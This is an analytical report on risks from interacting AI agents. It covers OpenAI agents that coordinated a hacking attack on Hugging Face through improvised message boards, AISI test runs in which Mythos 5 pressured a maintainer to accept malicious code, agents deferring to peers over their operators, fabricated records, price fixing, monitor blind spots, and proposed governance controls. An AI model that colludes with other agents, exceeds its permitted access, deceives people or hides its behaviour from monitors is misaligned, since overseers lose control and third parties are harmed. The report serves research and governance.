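There are two possible explanations for the sudden rise. The agents may have been willing to attack all along and lacked only the means, or seeing others attack may have made attacking seem acceptable. To test which is right, researchers could show some stuck agents a working method with no sign of peers, and show others a board where many peers are joining an attack but no method is given. Anderson cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that organizations of agents often behave less ethically than the same model acting alone. This makes a group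 effect more plausible, but it isn't evidence about these agents.

### Training agents to work together

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to delegate work to subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. This training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in successful runs. A subagent that does what its orchestrator asks will usually help the run succeed. A model could therefore learn to treat any message from another agent as an instruction, even when the sender has no authority over it.

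Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training was important in making its agents defer to others. The transcripts show signs of this deference. When an experiment would sacrifice its own task, one agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." An OpenAI researcher also suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training could explain why they accepted assignments. Wijk and colleagues couldn't check this because their investigation didn't cover causes in training.

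OpenAI's technical report deals mainly with a related behavior, improvising ways to communicate. OpenAI attributes this to the same training, because working with other agents helped the models succeed there. It reviewed the models' reasoning in one training run that contributed to the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

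That increase suggests that something in training encouraged the behavior, but not that the official tool did. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and OpenAI says the research model trained while such a board was available. If messages there helped agents complete their tasks, training would have rewarded using the board, which would explain the increase more directly than the official tool does.

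The research model's persistence may have contributed too. OpenAI had trained it to keep working on hard problems, and agents with larger reasoning budgets could be more likely to join the board. OpenAI could test how much the official tool mattered by training two otherwise identical models, one with the tool and one without, and giving both impossible tasks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs, work that could take weeks or months.

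### How unusual the conditions were

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Its security tools were running and raised several alerts, but it had no automated monitoring of these agents' reasoning. Anderson's statement that OpenAI also disabled monitoring on purpose is therefore only partly right. OpenAI had used automated reasoning monitoring mostly for its internal coding agents, and it says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

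OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its commercial products, and the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, but an effect that large would be hard to produce by choosing favorable numbers. An ordinary user's agents would probably behave much better than those in the original run.

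The conditions are less unusual inside an AI company. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training it can't easily ensure that every task is solvable, and its research agents often ran without the safeguards in its products. The first message OpenAI found on an improvised board, on May 12, came from an agent that needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. The agent asked whether another agent could upload the file, a request unrelated to hacking.

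### The UK institute's test runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests what models could do if someone misused them. For these tests, it gives them open internet access and disables some of their safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI's agents made 122 attempts at hacking challenges.

In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, according to an AISI statement quoted by Cyber Daily. AISI counted 19 such actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. That split shows which model is more prone to such behavior only if both made a similar number of attempts.

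In one case, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes. But AISI hadn't expected behavior this severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and it saw signs that the agents may have been deceptive.

Anderson reports that Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. This was on a far smaller scale than the Hugging Face attack. An agent can use an account that another agent left behind without any agreement between them, so some of the apparent coordination may be closer to one agent finding another's tools.

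Agents misbehaved in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 percent, but the runs were connected, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance of misbehavior in this test. If one agent's account made the next agent's misbehavior easier, a single early decision could have led to several of the ten.

Unclear instructions may have contributed. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. That might excuse an agent for looking something up on an outside website, but it is a poor excuse for trying to get malicious code into other people's software.

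Most of the behavior in this case came from another company's model, so the tendency to coordinate across runs isn't limited to OpenAI. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work as subagents too. If it does, the same training could explain both incidents. He would find that less worrying than models learning to coordinate as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks.

### Four lessons and how well they hold up

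Anderson drew four lessons from the incidents, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate safely. He wrote on the day the two long reports on Hugging Face came out but relied on OpenAI's earlier disclosures, so the newer evidence partly tests his claims.

**Safe agents can form an unsafe group.** This fits the theoretical result that agents may accept correction when alone but not in a group. The espionage campaign is a clear example, because each subagent's task looked harmless. The Hugging Face incident is a weaker one, since most of the agents that found the board were probably already misbehaving. Either way, Anderson is right that developers' safety reports contain almost no tests of groups. The exceptions are Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

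**Many agents can go wrong at once.** Discussions of AI risk often concern a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. Anderson argues that a model can also be dangerous if it misbehaves only in certain situations, because every copy in that situation may misbehave together. The cause could be a message passed between agents, as in the experiments on mind viruses, or something in their shared environment.

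The Hugging Face transcripts show agents responding in very similar ways to the same trigger, an impossible task. Agents separately set up two message boards within about five hours, and two agents independently came up with personal mailboxes. Agents also immediately understood terse messages that investigators thought lacked enough context, perhaps because the agents shared a model and had similar tasks. But about 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands used the board, so running at the same time doesn't make all copies of a model go wrong together.

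Anderson concludes that the model monitoring a group should differ from the models in it, and ideally come from another developer. The investigators' own experience supports this. One of their GPT-5.6 Sol agents reviewed a case in which an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but its review failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer called the behavior less concerning because other agents on the board had approved it. A monitor from another company would probably share fewer of these blind spots, though research on correlated errors suggests it might still share some.

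**Rogue swarms tend towards ambitious goals.** This is the most speculative of the four, and Anderson himself calls the evidence from Hugging Face mixed. He gives three reasons:

- Agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they are more likely to recruit others.
- If members of a swarm sometimes pick up new goals, the more ambitious goals will spread further, because they give agents more reason to seek influence.
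- When developers shut swarms down, the ones that survive will be the most persistent and best hidden.

The incident supports only half of the argument about recruitment. Agents did look for help when they got stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were broken. An impossible goal, even a modest one, leads an agent to seek help just as surely as an ambitious goal does. As models improve, they will be able to achieve more modest goals on their own, so ambition may come to matter more, but agents will still face impossible tasks as long as developers set them by mistake.

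The agents' goals also changed little over the days that investigators studied. The agents gained much more access than they started with, and 66 of the 100 in the table wanted infrastructure or credentials, but mostly as a means of passing the test. The agent that sent out a tenth of the assignments seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the attack turned up nothing useful about its task. If the agents' goals had grown, they would more likely have kept their new access and looked for other uses for it.

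Anderson cites the agents' rebuilding of their message board after OpenAI erased the first one as an example of survival. But the agents on the second board were in new runs, and the agent that founded it appears to have come up with the idea independently. Their main link to the earlier agents was their training. This suggests that a developer who deletes a swarm's messages but keeps the same model should expect the swarm to return, whatever its goals.

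A better example of one group's work outliving it came on July 19, when agents running on a different OpenAI model found code and keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. But the code and keys survived because nobody had removed them, and the agents that left them may have been no more persistent or ambitious than the others.

**Fixing one kind of failure can cause another.** Training agents to cooperate fully may make them collude, and training them to compete may make them exploit each other, as in the vending contests. Anderson describes an intermediate case where several agents share a task and the developer rewards each for its own contribution. They would have an incentive to claim credit for others' work, or to hide their own to prevent copying. He doesn't expect a second model that penalizes bad behavior to solve this, because agents could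 learn to misbehave in ways it doesn't detect.

The Hugging Face incident falls at the cooperative end of this range. The investigators saw no sign of agents leaving the hard work to others, and many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. A developer would welcome this behavior in an authorized team. The agents also made coordination mistakes, overwriting each other's files and posting under each other's names. Training agents to avoid those mistakes would make them a more useful team, but also a more effective swarm if they ever worked together without permission again.

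## What expert reviews recommend

Two expert reviews from 2026 cover the risks of interacting agents. The broader one is the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of general-purpose AI that more than 30 countries support. According to Reid and colleagues, it covers agents in much more depth than the first edition did. The report concludes that agents' failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to step in, and that interactions between agents add more.

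Reid and colleagues' guide for the Australian government covers what organizations can do. They reviewed existing research and consulted ten people from industry, but didn't run experiments. They present their controls as options to weigh, not as instructions. Much of their evidence comes from simulations, and some of it concerns older software. For example, they cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German gas stations that adopted pricing software. In areas with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36 percent, although the programs couldn't send each other messages. Unlike the experiments on language models, this study provides evidence from a real market, but the software didn't use language models.

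### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to the rules that any two interacting agents are sure to share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Why one agent can trust another | Who can apply controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance | One organization governs all of them | Both come from the same organization | That organization |
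| Federated governance | Each organization governs its own, under shared rules | The shared rules bind both | Each organization, and whoever runs the shared system |
| Open environments | Each organization governs its own, with no shared rules | It can verify the other's claims, or else has no reason to trust it | Each organization, and voluntary groups that build shared infrastructure |

The tier depends on who runs the agents, not on the technology. Two copies of the same agent fall under singular governance if one company runs both, but they are in an open environment if two strangers run them on the internet. The risks accumulate from tier to tier, so a company in an open environment still faces all the problems that can arise between its own agents.

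Reid and colleagues say that a company enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there, but their warning about customer service suggests that this isn't always true. A company may build a chatbot for human customers and assume that it governs every agent involved. If a customer then sends an agent to do the talking, the chatbot is dealing with an agent that the company doesn't govern, and the company may not notice.

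### One company's agents in all three tiers

Three of Reid and colleagues' examples could easily come from the same company.

The first scenario takes place entirely inside the company. A contractor asks the company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from the head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

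The control here is a structured handoff, a form with a field for each necessary detail. If the airport field is empty, the booking agent asks for the airport instead of guessing. The company can introduce this form without anyone else's permission because it runs both agents. But a form only catches omissions its designer thought of. If the contractor needs a wheelchair-accessible room and the form has no field for that, the request can get lost even though the form looks complete.

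The company also has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use, which Reid and colleagues consider an open problem. A normal risk assessment lists everything a system might do, but nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent, so many such systems never get past the trial stage. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies could approve an agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or treat it like an apprentice and gather evidence about its work over time, although a company can't hold an agent accountable for its mistakes as it could an apprentice.

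In the second example, the company's purchasing agent negotiates with other companies' sales agents for server hardware in an online marketplace. The company authorizes it to spend up to $20,000. A few days into the negotiations, a manager realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

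The company can fix this by making the agent check its authority again just before it commits. Other protections need the marketplace's cooperation, such as requiring both agents to restate the terms before a deal or giving buyers and sellers a cooling-off period. Without these, the company has to go through a dispute process, and by then the seller may have shipped the servers. However, a cooling-off period would slow down every deal.

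Structured handoffs also work less well between companies. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer's agent that orders 18 units of coffee for "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on March 7, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on July 3. Every field is filled in, so neither agent has a reason to ask for clarification. The marketplace can define its terms to prevent this, but companies buy agents from vendors that follow different technical standards. No institution is clearly responsible for making those standards work together.

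In the third example, the purchasing agent goes onto the open internet to compare products and connects to a comparison tool it finds in a public registry. Nobody at the company knows who built the tool. It might favor a supplier that paid for it, or its output might contain hidden instructions. Such instructions are already common on Moltbook, where agents read each other's text. Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts at prompt injection there in 72 hours, though this doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

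The company can protect itself by limiting the agent to an approved list of tools and having it treat anything else it reads as information, never as instructions. This is safer, but the agent then can't use new tools, and the company may have sent it online to find them.

Alternatively, the company can join a voluntary network in which agents use registries to look up each other's identities and reputations. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance because several independent authorities share the same space. No company can build such a network alone, and most of the infrastructure is immature. The registries could also fail or mislead the agents that rely on them. AISI has found growing signs that AI systems wrote the tools agents connect to, so agents may increasingly depend on other agents' work even without exchanging messages.

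### The gap in testing

Testing each agent separately would probably not have revealed the problem with the flight. The chatbot accurately reported what the contractor had asked for, and the booking agent's assumptions were usually correct. A tester would have had to run both agents together on a request with missing details.

Testing agents separately can also miss what they can do as a group. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents learned about the scoring with help from others that had already finished. A hacking test that gives each task to one isolated agent can't measure this kind of ability.

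Reid and colleagues add that group failures often take many rounds of interaction to develop. They recommend starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions in a closed environment, then gradually adding more of both. Testers should also cause problems on purpose, for example by disabling a subagent or corrupting an intermediate result, to see whether the group recovers.

Thorough testing takes far more work as agents are added. If five agents can each be in one of ten states, the group has 100,000 possible combinations, and with ten agents it has 10 billion. Testers also have to repeat each run, because the same starting point can lead to different results.

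Developers report little of this in their system cards, which describe the safety tests they ran on a new model. Anderson found in late August that the only exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. Vending-Bench Arena can reveal price fixing and lies among competitors, but not whether 50 cooperating copies of a model could do something dangerous that one copy couldn't. Anderson's finding doesn't cover system cards published since then.

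Anthropic's August study comes closer to the kind of test that is missing, because it compared several models in swarms of different sizes. But Anthropic published it as research rather than in a system card. A developer could go further by giving the same hacking tasks to one agent, to several separate agents and to a group that can communicate, all with the same total budget. Comparing the separate agents with the group would show how much communication adds.

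Regulation has a similar gap, according to Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate each model and reduce its risks. Social Europe compares this to financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, when regulators examined individual banks but neglected the system as a whole. The comparison is good, but single models still need testing, just as regulators still examine individual banks. A model that is dangerous alone is unlikely to become safe in a group.

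Testing is hardest when the agents belong to different companies, because no company can inspect or copy the others' agents. Reid and colleagues propose requiring participants in a shared system to test their agents together in a closed copy of it. A company that can't do this has to build stand-ins for the other agents. It could use copies of its own agent, but those may have the same weaknesses.

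### Proposed controls and their costs

The simplest proposal is to check work as it passes between agents. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an orchestrator can stop some errors that groups of independent agents let through, but the groups with an orchestrator took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. Reid and colleagues also recommend comparing the final result with the user's original request, because the two may not match even if every agent did its own part correctly.

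The timing of checks also matters. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of groups of agents with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A developer who can run only one intermediate check should probably check the plan.

A checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may miss the same errors, so Anderson suggests using a different model, as do Reid and colleagues. The developer then has to pay for and maintain several models, and some may be weaker than the best one available.

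Mixing different models doesn't always help, as an incident in the AI Village shows. The AI Village is a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In 2025, while the agents were planning an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

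The agents in this case ran on models from more than one company, but they all trusted the same file. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have addressed the problem more directly. Such records require each running agent to have its own lasting identity, linked to a person or company responsible for it.

If agents have lasting identities, a marketplace can also track their reputations. Suppose an agent gains $500 by cheating a customer, but the bad review costs it $50 on each of its next 20 deals, leaving it $500 worse off. If its owner can instead replace it with a new agent for $10, and customers treat new agents like established ones, cheating earns $490. Reputation therefore deters cheating only if a new identity is expensive or customers are wary of newcomers, and either condition makes it harder for honest newcomers to enter the market. Reputation also won't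 stop an agent that behaves well until it can gain more than $1,000 by cheating once.

Identity records don't always settle who is to blame. Social Europe points out that liability law is built around one actor, one action and one harm, but thousands of reasonable actions can add up to a harm that nobody caused alone. Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who is responsible for each part of a system. This gives victims someone to hold accountable, though that person may have had little power to prevent the harm.

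Other proposals limit what agents can tell each other. Having agents fill in fixed forms instead of writing free text leaves less room for hidden instructions or offers to fix prices. A developer can also have a separate model paraphrase every message, which disrupts many hidden signals but not all. Both methods may also remove useful details.

Agents may also reveal private information by accident. Reid and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which language models leaked private information in roughly 40 percent of cases when they summarized meetings, despite instructions to protect it. The study is from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better. A more dependable solution than instructions is to give the agent a placeholder instead of a customer's real name and have ordinary software fill in the name only if the recipient has permission to see it. This works well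 for names and account numbers but not when an agent needs the private information to make a decision.

A less obvious drawback of monitoring agents' messages is that agents may learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it if developers train them on the monitor's findings. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping these findings out of training, although this means giving up an obvious way to correct the behavior.

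People can settle conflicts that agents can't, such as incompatible instructions from the agents' users, but people are slow. If 20 agents each sent 15 approval requests per hour, and each request took two minutes to review, the company would need ten reviewers. If it sent only the riskiest tenth to a person, one reviewer would be enough, but no one would see a dangerous request that the system had rated as safe.

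Reviewers also tend to trust automated systems too much, and they may start approving requests by reflex when they are tired. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches. This at least lets a company detect when its human oversight has stopped working.

The last group of proposals relies on the environment to enforce shared rules. In a simulation called GovSim, Piatti and colleagues had language models share a limited but renewable resource, such as fish. With neutral instructions, the models usually depleted it quickly, although they could have sustained it. If one agent holds back, the others can take what it leaves, but a platform can solve the problem by setting quotas or charging for use.

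A platform can also slow agents down. Suppose thousands of shopping agents switch to the same insurer after a small price cut. The insurer then raises its price, and the agents all switch to another insurer. A delay before each switch would reduce these swings, but customers would have to wait longer for a better price.

Enforcement by the environment is especially important for price fixing, because a company usually profits when its agent fixes prices and has little reason to stop it. In Garra's pricing experiment, a penalty built into the market also lowered high prices more than a warning did.

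However, a marketplace has to detect price fixing before it can punish it. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace that detects it by reading the agents' reasoning or looking for matching price rises. Neither method is as reliable as their example suggests. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 1 in 300 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so a monitor could easily miss the motive. Prices may also rise together because every seller's costs have gone up, and suspending all of those sellers would punish honest ones.

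### Institutions, better models or simpler designs

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues for investing as much in the environment that agents share as in alignment, the work of making each model behave as people want. In its hypothetical example, 100 fishing boats hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while ten continue and return with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time.

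A fine could change this even if none of the captains cared about whales. If a trip earns $1,000 and the fine is $5,000, ignoring the warning stops being profitable once the harbor authority catches more than one offender in five. Agents mostly have no such authority over them. Bariach and Law still consider training safe models essential, but they expect some agents in any large environment to be badly aligned or deliberately harmful.

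Anthropic similarly argues that markets, courts and peer review change people's incentives rather than making them better judges of the truth, so that others are more likely to notice and correct misplaced trust. It also suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common practices, though it says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and how cooperative their model is.

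The Hugging Face incident is a reason for caution about that idea, because those agents used a forum to organize their attack. A forum is a safeguard only if someone outside the group can see what happens there and step in.

Anthropic also provides some of the best evidence that better models can solve much of the problem. Mythos 5 agents did well at sharing private facts and at settling the conflict over programming languages, without courts or reputations. But the Mythos models often used force first, and Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily cooperate better.

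Others would avoid the problem by using simpler systems. Yan still defaults to a single agent that does all the writing. Reid and colleagues advise companies to ask whether a task needs an autonomous agent at all. Some of the companies they consulted already use a cautious design for customer service, in which one agent passes a question to a specialist along with the entire original context. Usually only one agent is active at a time, so misunderstandings are unlikely.

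The case for simpler designs and better models is strongest inside a single company, which can remove unnecessary agents, choose a better model and test the whole system. It is weaker in a marketplace or on the open internet, where a company can't redesign the other agents and it is harder to do without shared rules. However, nobody has shown that the proposed institutions would work for agents on a large scale.

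Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* is more pessimistic, arguing that nobody can impose alignment on every AI company and that some agents will eventually pay for their own computing and have no human owner. Such independence goes well beyond what has happened so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain other computers to run on, so OpenAI could still have shut them down.

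If the prediction is right, it also makes agents harder to control through institutions, since a court can't easily fine an agent that has no owner. Marketplaces and payment companies could still refuse to deal with agents that can't name a responsible person. This would work only if most of them refused, because otherwise the agents would move to the ones that didn't.

A more drastic option is to stop developing more capable AI. David Krueger, a safety researcher whom CBS News interviewed for *What is an "AI swarm"*, founded Evitable, a nonprofit that advocates a moratorium on AI development. A moratorium could prevent more capable swarms, but companies would still need rules for the agents they already use.
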